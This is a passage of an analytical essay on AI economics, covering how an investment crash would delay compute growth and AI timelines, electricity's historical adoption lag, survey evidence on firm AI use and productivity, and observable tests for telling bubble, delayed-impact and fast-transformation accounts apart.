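Epoch AI estimated the delivery and building times. Altogether, most of the effect would come one and a half to three and a half years after the crash.

Among the big AI developers, OpenAI is the most exposed. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), it is on course to burn $45 billion of cash this year and $40 billion in 2027, when revenue is forecast to triple to $105 billion. If revenue instead stayed at its present rate of about $50 billion a year and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would need $95 billion from investors and lenders in 2027. It has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end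 of the decade, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba* (2026).

The neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips and mostly buy them with borrowed money, are in more immediate trouble. EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026) reports that the largest, CoreWeave, had about $50 billion of debt in October and a bond yielding around 15 per cent. A month later, Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* put the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds at almost 18 per cent. If chips last five years, they have to earn 32 per cent of their cost each year to return 18 per cent, about a fifth more than the 26.4 per cent needed to return 10 per cent.

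The large technology companies have other businesses to pay for their chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). If they couldn't borrow and spent only what their operations brought in, they would have to cut this spending by 14 per cent, but it would still be 88 per cent higher than a year earlier.

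That sum is a little too optimistic, since it pools Microsoft's surplus with Oracle's deficit and leaves nothing for dividends. But it suggests that a loss of credit alone wouldn't stop the biggest builders. They would have to choose to stop, perhaps because their shareholders insisted. Shareholder pressure might not work at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes, as Transformer points out.

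### Why computing power keeps arriving after a crash

Much of the next two years' supply is already on order. The chip maker Micron has already sold more than 75 per cent of its output for the 2027 financial year, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has filled nearly all its 2027 capacity, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimates that buyers have reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). The five big technology companies have also signed about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that haven't begun.

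Buyers can break contracts or go bankrupt. Order books may also overstate demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several chip makers may be counting on the same orders from the same few customers. Even so, if one customer fails, the chips usually go to another at a lower price. The world ends up with less computing power only if factories make fewer chips or builders leave sites empty. A builder who has waited years for a grid connection, as many do in northern Virginia, has a strong reason to use it.

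Epoch argues that these delays grow with the size of the project:

| A developer's investment in computing power | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
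| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors who are unsure whether AI will be profitable would rather expand in stages and check the returns before each one, so longer lead times also make them wait longer for those returns. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

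The estimate is rough. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch uses eight months per tenfold increase as its central figure and says it could be four. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects normally took one to two years. Epoch still considers a slowdown likely, but none of its reasons involves a crash.

Because data centres take years to build, a crash would reduce new capacity only after a delay, and the shortage would outlast the crash. If funding dried up in early 2027 and came back in early 2029, data centres already under construction would keep opening through 2027 and much of 2028. The shortage would then last until about 2031, when projects started in 2029 opened. Todd makes the point about delay in his exchange, arguing that a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect and that new advances might have revived investment by then. His correspondent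 changed his mind and now doubts that lower investment and weaker models would reinforce each other for long. Todd concedes that his case has weakened since he first made it, because debt now pays for more of the spending.

### How long would the setback be?

Suppose that training compute normally grows by a factor of g each year. A bust reduces this to h for D years, and then the old rate returns. At the end of the bust, compute has grown by h to the power of D. On the old trend it would have grown that much in only D × ln h ÷ ln g years. The setback is the difference:

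setback = D × (1 − ln h ÷ ln g)

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year during a two-year bust, it would increase by a factor of 2.25 in total. That increase would normally take about six months, so the bust would set compute growth back by about 18 months. Growth of 1.5-fold a year is slightly faster than the 1.3-fold companies would get if they held spending flat and each dollar bought 30 per cent more computing power every year.

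Better algorithms shorten the setback because they let researchers do more with the chips they have. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If it keeps tripling during the bust, effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 4.5-fold a year instead of the usual 15-fold, and the setback falls to about 0.9 years. The table gives some variations.

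| Case | Normal yearly growth | Growth during the bust | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year bust, compute only | 5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 years |
| Two-year bust, algorithms keep tripling | 15 times | 4.5 times | 0.9 years |
| Two-year bust, algorithms only double | 15 times | 3 times | 1.2 years |
| Two-year bust, but compute growth would have slowed to threefold anyway | 9 times | 4.5 times | 0.6 years |
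| Four-year bust, algorithms keep tripling | 15 times | 4.5 times | 1.8 years |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. The fourth row matters because a bust does less damage to a trend that was about to slow down, and Epoch expected fivefold growth to last only another year or two from 2025, while developers devoted a rising share of their chips to training.

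The formula assumes that progress depends only on effective compute, and that after the bust companies resume the old growth rate without catching up. They might partly catch up by buying a failed rival's data centres cheaply. Growth might also never return to the old rate, and then the setback would have no fixed length. A permanent fall from 15-fold to 4.5-fold growth would make the same amount of progress take 1.8 times as long (ln 15 ÷ ln 4.5), so a model that was five years away would be nine years away. If algorithmic progress contributed nothing, the factor would be 4 and the wait about 20 years.

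A setback of a year or two would also delay only the models that come after the shortage begins, which would be too late to affect the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027.

### What forecasters expect

Benjamin Todd wrote in 2024 that a 50 per cent fall in AI share prices might push back his estimate for transformative AI "by a couple of years", but he gave no calculation. At the growth rates in the second row of the table, a bust would have to last about four and a half years to cause a two-year delay. That is longer than most technology slumps but much shorter than the AI winter that followed 1987.

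Around the end of 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed forecasts of AI computing power, expected developers to train models with 100 to 400 times as much compute as the best models then in use, probably between 2029 and 2031. He thought spending would level off after that unless AI had become far more capable. If the bubble burst, compute in 2031 might be as little as a third of the 200 to 400 times in his optimistic case.

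Compute growth of 300-fold over five and a half years is 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate a threefold shortfall amounts to about one year of growth. The same shortfall would amount to about four years if compute were growing by only 30 per cent a year, as it might once spending had levelled off. A bust late in the boom could therefore cause a longer delay than one in the middle of it.

Nesov expects a crash to do little damage because he thinks only one company has to keep going. That company would need 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing power for training by 2030 and as much again to serve customers. He thought revenue of $40–80 billion a year could pay for this. He called annual revenue of $50 billion by 2030 a very conservative guess for the leading model company, and Anthropic passed that figure in 2026. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing in the first half of that year.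 At an annual rate, the same share of its third-quarter revenue would be about $37 billion, which is close to the bottom of Nesov's range even without outside money.

Zvi Mowshowitz expects a financial crisis to have at most modest effects on when anyone develops dangerous superintelligence. One reader objected that AI companies must raise huge sums for data centres and for skilled people to produce training data, and that responsible investors would stop providing the money. Another commenter found this plausible but replied that governments could fund the work instead. A government that wanted AI for military reasons wouldn't need the investment to be profitable, though American voters had just turned against data centres when the question became urgent.

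The objection is strong for OpenAI and the neoclouds but weak for Google, which can pay for most of its chips out of its own earnings. Losing some competitors might even help the richest developers. They would then have less reason to hurry, though, because much of the current spending comes from fear of falling behind.

Transformer observed in 2025 that almost no forecasts of AGI allowed for a slowdown in investment. It seems right to allow for one, but the published estimates and the formula both suggest that an ordinary bust would add a delay of one or two years. Under the formula, a ten-year delay would require a bust of about 13 years with no algorithmic progress, or about 22 years if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling.

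### What a crash causes and what it reveals

Todd's figure of a couple of years is a change in his forecast, which can be larger than the delay a crash would itself cause. A crash takes money away from AI research, but it may also be a sign that the technology was already doing worse than people thought.

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI will arrive in either 2032 or 2042, with equal probability, so her average is 2037. She thinks a crash is 30 per cent likely in the first case and 60 per cent likely in the second, because slow progress disappoints investors. After a crash, she should raise the probability of the slow case to two-thirds, which moves her average by 1.7 years, to late 2038, even though nothing has delayed AI. If lost funding then delays AI by 0.9 years, her forecast moves by 2.6 years in total.

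How much we can learn about AI progress from a crash depends on its cause. Export controls on rare metals or a crisis over Taiwan could bring down AI shares for reasons unrelated to whether the models can improve. The commenter who mentioned governments expected progress to slow first, with the bubble bursting after METR's time horizon goes back to doubling every seven months. In that case, the crash would not be responsible for the whole delay. AI shares fell in 2026 without any such slowdown in METR's measurements.

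The autumn drop provides little information of this kind, because elections, interest rates and a scandal at Nvidia explain much of it. OpenAI's stalled revenue is more informative. Expansión reports that consumers and businesses spent less on the new GPT-6.2 model than OpenAI had planned, and also mentions growing competition from Anthropic. If customers had simply moved to Claude, the shortfall would be bad news for OpenAI but almost no evidence about AI in general.

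Forecasters should also treat rises and falls in share prices alike. Anyone who lengthens their timeline after a crash should have shortened it during the boom. A forecaster who already follows test results and revenue has less to learn from share prices.

### Spending plans after the fall of autumn 2026

The largest companies had not announced a general retreat by early December. The table takes the figures for the five big technology companies from IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), Amazon's 2027 plan from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), Nebius's figures from IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Crashes 15%* (2026) and CoreWeave's from Fakti.bg.

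| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Latest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220bn | Clearly more in 2027 |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn, after an increase | "Significantly" more in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170–190bn | Trimmed its forecast |
| Meta | $135–145bn | Raised the bottom of the range |
| Oracle | $90–95bn (year to May 2027) | Up from $55.7bn the year before |
| CoreWeave | $37–39bn | Won't expand "at any cost", in Fakti.bg's paraphrase |
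| Nebius | About $27bn, after an increase | $40–45bn in 2027 |

These plans are weaker evidence of resolve than they look. The four biggest spenders reported in late October, after the Nasdaq's peak but before its worst days in November. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, announced its plan on 12 November, and its shares fell 15 per cent that day. By 25 November they had fallen to $77.81, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026), a price that values the company at about $20 billion. Nebius plans to spend more than twice that in 2027, so it can't raise most of the money by selling shares. The plan depends on lenders, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a big equipment maker, had just said that its financing arm doesn't lend to neoclouds.

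In a November survey by Bank of America that PYMNTS cites, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut to its spending plans within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to raise their capital spending. AI customers had seemed less likely to cut back. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies planned to reduce their AI budgets, but that survey ran between May and July, before American AI shares fell.

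In a forecast published on 30 November, Moody's still expected capex at the five big technology companies and CoreWeave to rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. If each dollar also buys 30 per cent more computing power, purchases of computing power would grow about 1.6-fold in 2027, or less if the chip shortage keeps pushing up prices. JPMorgan, which counts spending more broadly, expects AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Purchases of computing power would then grow by only about 30 per cent in 2028, even without a crash.

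Some of the caution began before the market fell. In August Nvidia cut a proposed financial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026). Some future delays will have little to do with funding. After the midterm elections the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the US in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The effects of a loss of funding in 2026 would also begin to show around 2028, so it will be hard to tell how much investors and voters each contributed to a slowdown that year.

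## How long from capable systems to large economic effects?

Even if neither investors nor voters slow AI development, the economy could take years to make much use of it, because firms have to reorganise first. Economists faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s, when computers improved rapidly and productivity hardly moved. David (1990) responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* with the history of the electric motor, which people on all sides of the AI debate now cite.

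### Forty years for the electric motor

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

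Factories switched to electricity in three steps:

1. From about 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.
2. From the mid to late 1890s, builders of new plants began to divide the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft.
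3. Mostly in the 1920s, factories gave each machine its own motor. The shafts disappeared, so buildings could be lighter and have only one storey, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

The first step saved some fuel or let a mill draw power from a distant river. The third changed how a factory worked, and productivity rose sharply only when that change became common. The table combines David's estimate for 1900 with figures from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

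| Year | Share of US factory machinery driven by electric motors |
|---|---|
| About 1900 | 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

US manufacturers' total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 per cent a year over the next ten years. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they shared. On the index that Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 52 per cent in ten years.

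The delay arose because it didn't pay to replace factories that still worked, as David says in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity was also expensive until large regional utilities lowered its price during the First World War.

David and Wright attribute the boom of the 1920s to the combination of electricity and a change in the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants had arrived each year. The war and then new laws stopped this, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers now had good reasons to save labour and keep experienced staff. The 40-year lag therefore partly reflects the labour market of the time.

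Applying electricity's timeline directly to AI would be a mistake, because the result depends on which year is taken as AI's starting point. The surge from electricity began in 1919, 38 years after Edison's first central power stations, which David dates to 1881. The same lag would put AI's surge in 2060 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but in 2050 if counted from the advances in neural networks of 2012.

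### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can also make the early years look worse than they are. As *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains, a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment in things like new procedures and staff training, which national accounts mostly miss. The accounts include the wages of the people who do this work, but not the value of what they create.

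Take a firm with 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of products a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making products and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year, all 100 are back in production, and the new methods make them 4 per cent more productive.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making products | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
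| Sales | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.4m |
| Unrecorded investment, valued at cost | $0 | $1.0m | $0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |
| Output per worker, including the investment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |

A statistician would record productivity falling by 10 per cent in the second year and rising by almost 16 per cent in the third. It was actually flat in the second year and rose by 4 per cent in the third. Measured growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

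The error can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017, once they allowed for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software. But they inferred that investment from share prices, reasoning that a company worth much more than its equipment must own something else of value. Anyone who used this method on AI companies during a bubble would count some of the overpricing as investment.

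The J-curve can also hide only so much growth. Unrecorded investment lowers the measured growth rate only when it rises as a share of output, because a steady share lowers measured output by the same proportion every year. To hide one percentage point of US growth in 2026, firms would have had to increase their unrecorded spending on reorganisation by about $300 billion in a single year, nearly three times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. That is possible, since salaries for the people doing the reorganising can easily exceed the cost of the software, but nobody has shown that it happened.

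### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods and services, so a builder who used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used that question to estimate that the share of firms using AI, weighted by number of employees, was 11 per cent in November 2025 and had recently fallen by one percentage point. Mint also cites a measure of daily AI use at work, which rose only from 12.1 to 12.6 per cent in a year.

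The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months under the new wording. That growth makes Mint's claim of stagnation look out of date. The difference between 11 and 18 per cent isn't growth, since both the wording and the weighting changed.

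Executives report much higher use. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), surveyed the heads and finance chiefs of about 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Klement reports in *High hopes* that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, and the Japanese technology site @IT gives a figure of 78 per cent for the US. The survey included older kinds of machine learning. Larger firms were also more likely to use AI, and most of the firms in the Census Bureau's figures are small.

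Few of those executives used it much themselves. They averaged 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent didn't use it at all.

In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. People who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so both figures are likely too high for small businesses in general, and the gap between them is more informative. Owners who use AI are also giving it more serious work, with the share using it for financial analysis and planning rising from 18 to 42 per cent in two years.

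All these surveys measure use. A firm can count as a user because someone there asked a chatbot a question last week.

### What firms get out of it

In the NBER survey, 89 per cent of executives also reported no effect from AI on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29 per cent. If all of that came from the other 11 per cent of firms, and none of them lost productivity, those firms gained about 2.6 per cent on average (0.29 ÷ 0.11). These figures are executives' unaudited estimates, and most of the period came before agents could do much.

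McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent, so the spread of agents hadn't yet made AI profitable for more companies. One flat year doesn't show that agents are unprofitable, because a company that began rolling them out in the spring might not see a profit from them by August.

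Studies of programmers come closest to measuring output directly. In work described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads showed no matching increase. At the upper end, developers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

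Some of the extra code may have gone into better software, which a count of releases would miss. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since people have limited time to try new programs and public counts exclude companies' internal tools. Still, the pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

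That figure is relative. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10 per cent, a 19 per cent gap would mean that employment in exposed jobs had fallen by 11 per cent (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). The figure also covers only a small part of the workforce, so a real effect could be invisible in national employment.

AI could cause such a gap because it does best at the routine tasks firms used to give beginners. But other causes would also affect the young first. Cautious companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Software companies, which have many of the jobs most exposed to AI, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. The whole US economy added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* reports economists' view that trade and immigration policy reduced both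 the demand for and supply of workers.

An earlier version of the research compared workers in different jobs at the same firm and still found a gap, so trouble at particular firms can't fully explain it. But a firm could cut junior programmers and keep junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

Employers report very little effect on jobs. More than 90 per cent of the executives in the NBER survey had seen no change in employment from AI over three years. Among the small businesses using AI in Goldman's survey, 84 per cent reported no change in staff, 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5 per cent had added some. Many employers may not count a vacancy they never advertised as a lost job, which would explain how their answers fit with the gap for young workers. AI probably explains part of that gap, but nobody has yet shown convincingly how much.

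### US productivity

An economy-wide effect should eventually appear in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. US productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Mutikani warns in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that quarterly figures are volatile. Over the year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 per cent.

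| Period | Annual growth in US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The first two rows show that productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than under the old trend, so the average worker now produces nearly 5 per cent more per hour than that trend implied. This looks encouraging, but almost half of that period came before ChatGPT was released.

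The last three rows, two of which come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, are harder to reconcile with an AI productivity boom. Productivity growth slowed from 2024 to 2026, while AI revenue multiplied and the models became far more capable. If AI were the main cause of the faster growth, growth would more likely have sped up over that period. Weak hiring may also have raised productivity, which rises when output grows and hours don't. In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent and hours at 0.1 per cent. AI might be one reason firms needed so few extra hours, but the national figures don't identify the cause.

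The productivity figures are also too imprecise to detect a modest effect. In March 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revised its estimate of productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. Over six years, that revision adds about 1 per cent to the level of productivity, which is more than Acemoglu expected from AI in ten years. Nobody could tell whether the data contain an effect of that size. Growth like that of American factories in the 1920s would be obvious in the data, but it hasn't started.

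### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

There are good reasons to expect AI to affect the economy faster than electricity did. A firm can start using AI without rebuilding anything. If owners replace their factories every 40 years at an even rate, replacing half of them takes 20 years. If firms replace their main software every ten years, also at an even rate, replacing half of it takes five. AI can also do part of the installation, for example by writing the code that connects it to an old database. Electricity finally showed its value in newly built factories designed around it, and new firms can likewise design their work around AI from the start.

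We can compare the speeds of adoption using the odds, which are the share that has adopted a technology divided by the share that hasn't. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the odds grow at a constant percentage rate.

- Electric motors went from 5 per cent of factory drive in about 1900 to 50 per cent in 1919. The odds rose 19-fold in 19 years, or about 17 per cent a year.
- AI went from 18 to 22 per cent of US firms in eight months. The odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28, which is about 46 per cent a year.

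At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Electricity took more than 35 years to supply half of the power that drove factory machinery. The estimate for AI is rough because it relies on eight months of rounded figures.

The comparison overstates AI adoption, though, because the electricity figures measure how much of the work motors did, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI even once. The share of working time spent using AI is a closer match. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week is using it for under 4 per cent of her working time, which is nearer to electricity's share in 1900 than in 1919. Executives' average use is also growing fast, rising by about half in less than a year, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

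People and firms are trying AI much faster than factories tried electric motors, but there is little sign yet that they are reorganising around it faster. Few firms have fully integrated AI, and the share reporting profits from it has not grown. Much of the data predates the best agents, so it can't rule out a sudden improvement. A lag as long as electricity's seems unlikely, but lags of five years and 20 years are both still plausible.

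### What the forecast dates refer to

The best-known forecasts differ by almost 90 years. The table gives the median dates from two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, as of July 2026; the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed its panels in April and May; and a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

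| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including a school exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
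| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, human-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, the experts' median of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. Their median probability for that condition is 80 per cent, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median is later. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

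Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Yet the survey produced dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap is therefore mostly a framing effect, and the 2116 date shouldn't count as evidence that diffusion takes decades. The answers are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. The newer survey is now three years old.

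On Metaculus, changing the tests moves the median forecast by four years. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its two groups the same question, and their medians were only three years apart. Opinions also vary within each group, which the medians don't show, so these figures aren't enough to conclude that definitions explain nearly all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work at the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

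The dates in the table are not forecasts of economic growth, but executives in the NBER survey were asked about something closer to it. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the three years to 2028. American executives expected 2.3 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent a year, which would be a real improvement but far from a transformation. However, 60 per cent of all the executives expected no effect.

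A forecaster who has a date for capable AI has to add a lag to get a date for large economic effects. The next table does this for three capability dates from the Metaculus and expert forecasts.

| Capable AI arrives | 2-year lag | 10-year lag | 38-year lag, as with electric motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 | 2038 | 2066 |
| 2032 | 2034 | 2042 | 2070 |
| 2050 | 2052 | 2060 | 2088 |

The answer changes by 22 years down a column and by 36 years along a row. Two people who agree on when capable AI will arrive can therefore disagree more about when its economic effects will follow than two people who use different definitions of AGI.

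The most extreme combinations of arrival date and lag are less likely than they look. Firms are already reorganising around today's AI, so some of the lag will have passed before more capable systems arrive, especially if they arrive late. A system that could beat top professionals at every desk job could also do much of the redesign, training and software work that makes the lag long, though it couldn't remove every legal or physical bottleneck.

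## Which observations would tell the accounts apart?

Nobody can yet tell whether the lag will be five years or 20, but some measurements will narrow the possibilities well before 2035. A measurement is useful only if the accounts predict different results for it. A fall in share prices isn't enough to tell the accounts apart, because two of them predict it.

Capability tests aren't enough to tell the accounts apart. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress. Two of these experts could therefore agree on a model's test results and still disagree about its economic effects.

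### Tests with thresholds and dates

The table gives rough, illustrative thresholds for each account, with recent values in brackets. No advocate of any account has agreed to these thresholds. The capex row covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave.

| Observation | Simple bubble | Delayed impact | Fast transformation | Ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined yearly revenue, end of 2028 ($108bn) | Under $108bn | $150–300bn | Over $500bn | $150–300bn |
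| Capex in 2028 (about $800bn in 2026) | Under $400bn, with no recovery by 2032 | Under $500bn, but over $800bn again by 2032 | Over $1.2tn | $500bn–1tn |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2028 compared with 2026 | Down by half or more | Down by a third or more | At least double | Within a third either way |
| Points gained per year on Epoch's index, 2027–2029 (about 14) | Under 5 | 8–15 | Over 25 | Any |
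| Cost of a completed office task of 4–8 hours, end of 2029, as a share of a person's cost | Over 100% | 25–75% | Under 10% | 25–75% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, 2030 (37%) | Under 37% | 40–60% | Over 80% | 40–60% |
| Yearly US productivity growth, 2028–2030 (2.2% since late 2019) | Under 2% | Under 2.5% | Over 5% | 1.5–3% |
| Yearly US productivity growth, 2033–2035 | Under 2% | Over 4% | Over 10% | 2–3.5% |
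| 30-year real interest rate in the US, end of 2028 compared with October 2026 | Lower | Lower | At least 2 points higher | Within 1 point |

The cost of a completed task is a better measure than the price of a token, because failed attempts and checking also cost money. If a checker catches every mistake and the system simply tries again, the cost is:

cost per completed task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

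Suppose an attempt costs $2, checking it costs $10 and half of all attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $24. Cutting the price of an attempt by 90 per cent lowers this only to $20.40, while raising the success rate to 80 per cent lowers it to $15. To track this cost over time, testers would need to repeat the same set of tasks every year and record the checkers' hours.

Revenue would be the earliest way to tell the simple bubble account from the delayed-impact account, because customers keep buying after the bust only under the delayed-impact account. A cutback in building would show up in chip orders well before it showed up in deliveries or new models.

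The fast-transformation account is the easiest to test, because several of its thresholds fall before 2030. Separating the delayed-impact account from the ordinary-technology account takes much longer. Their columns are identical for revenue, task costs and profits. Capex would differ if there were a bust, but ordinary technologies can have busts too, as railways did. The clearest difference is in productivity growth in 2033–2035, but even those years could be too early to tell, since some versions of the delayed-impact account put the large effects as late as 2040.

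### What interest rates might reveal

The table includes real interest rates (rates after inflation) because of an argument Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that people who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so rates rise in that case too.

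The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people discount spending a year from now. It includes the risk that they won't be alive to enjoy it.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per head.
- σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when interest rates change.

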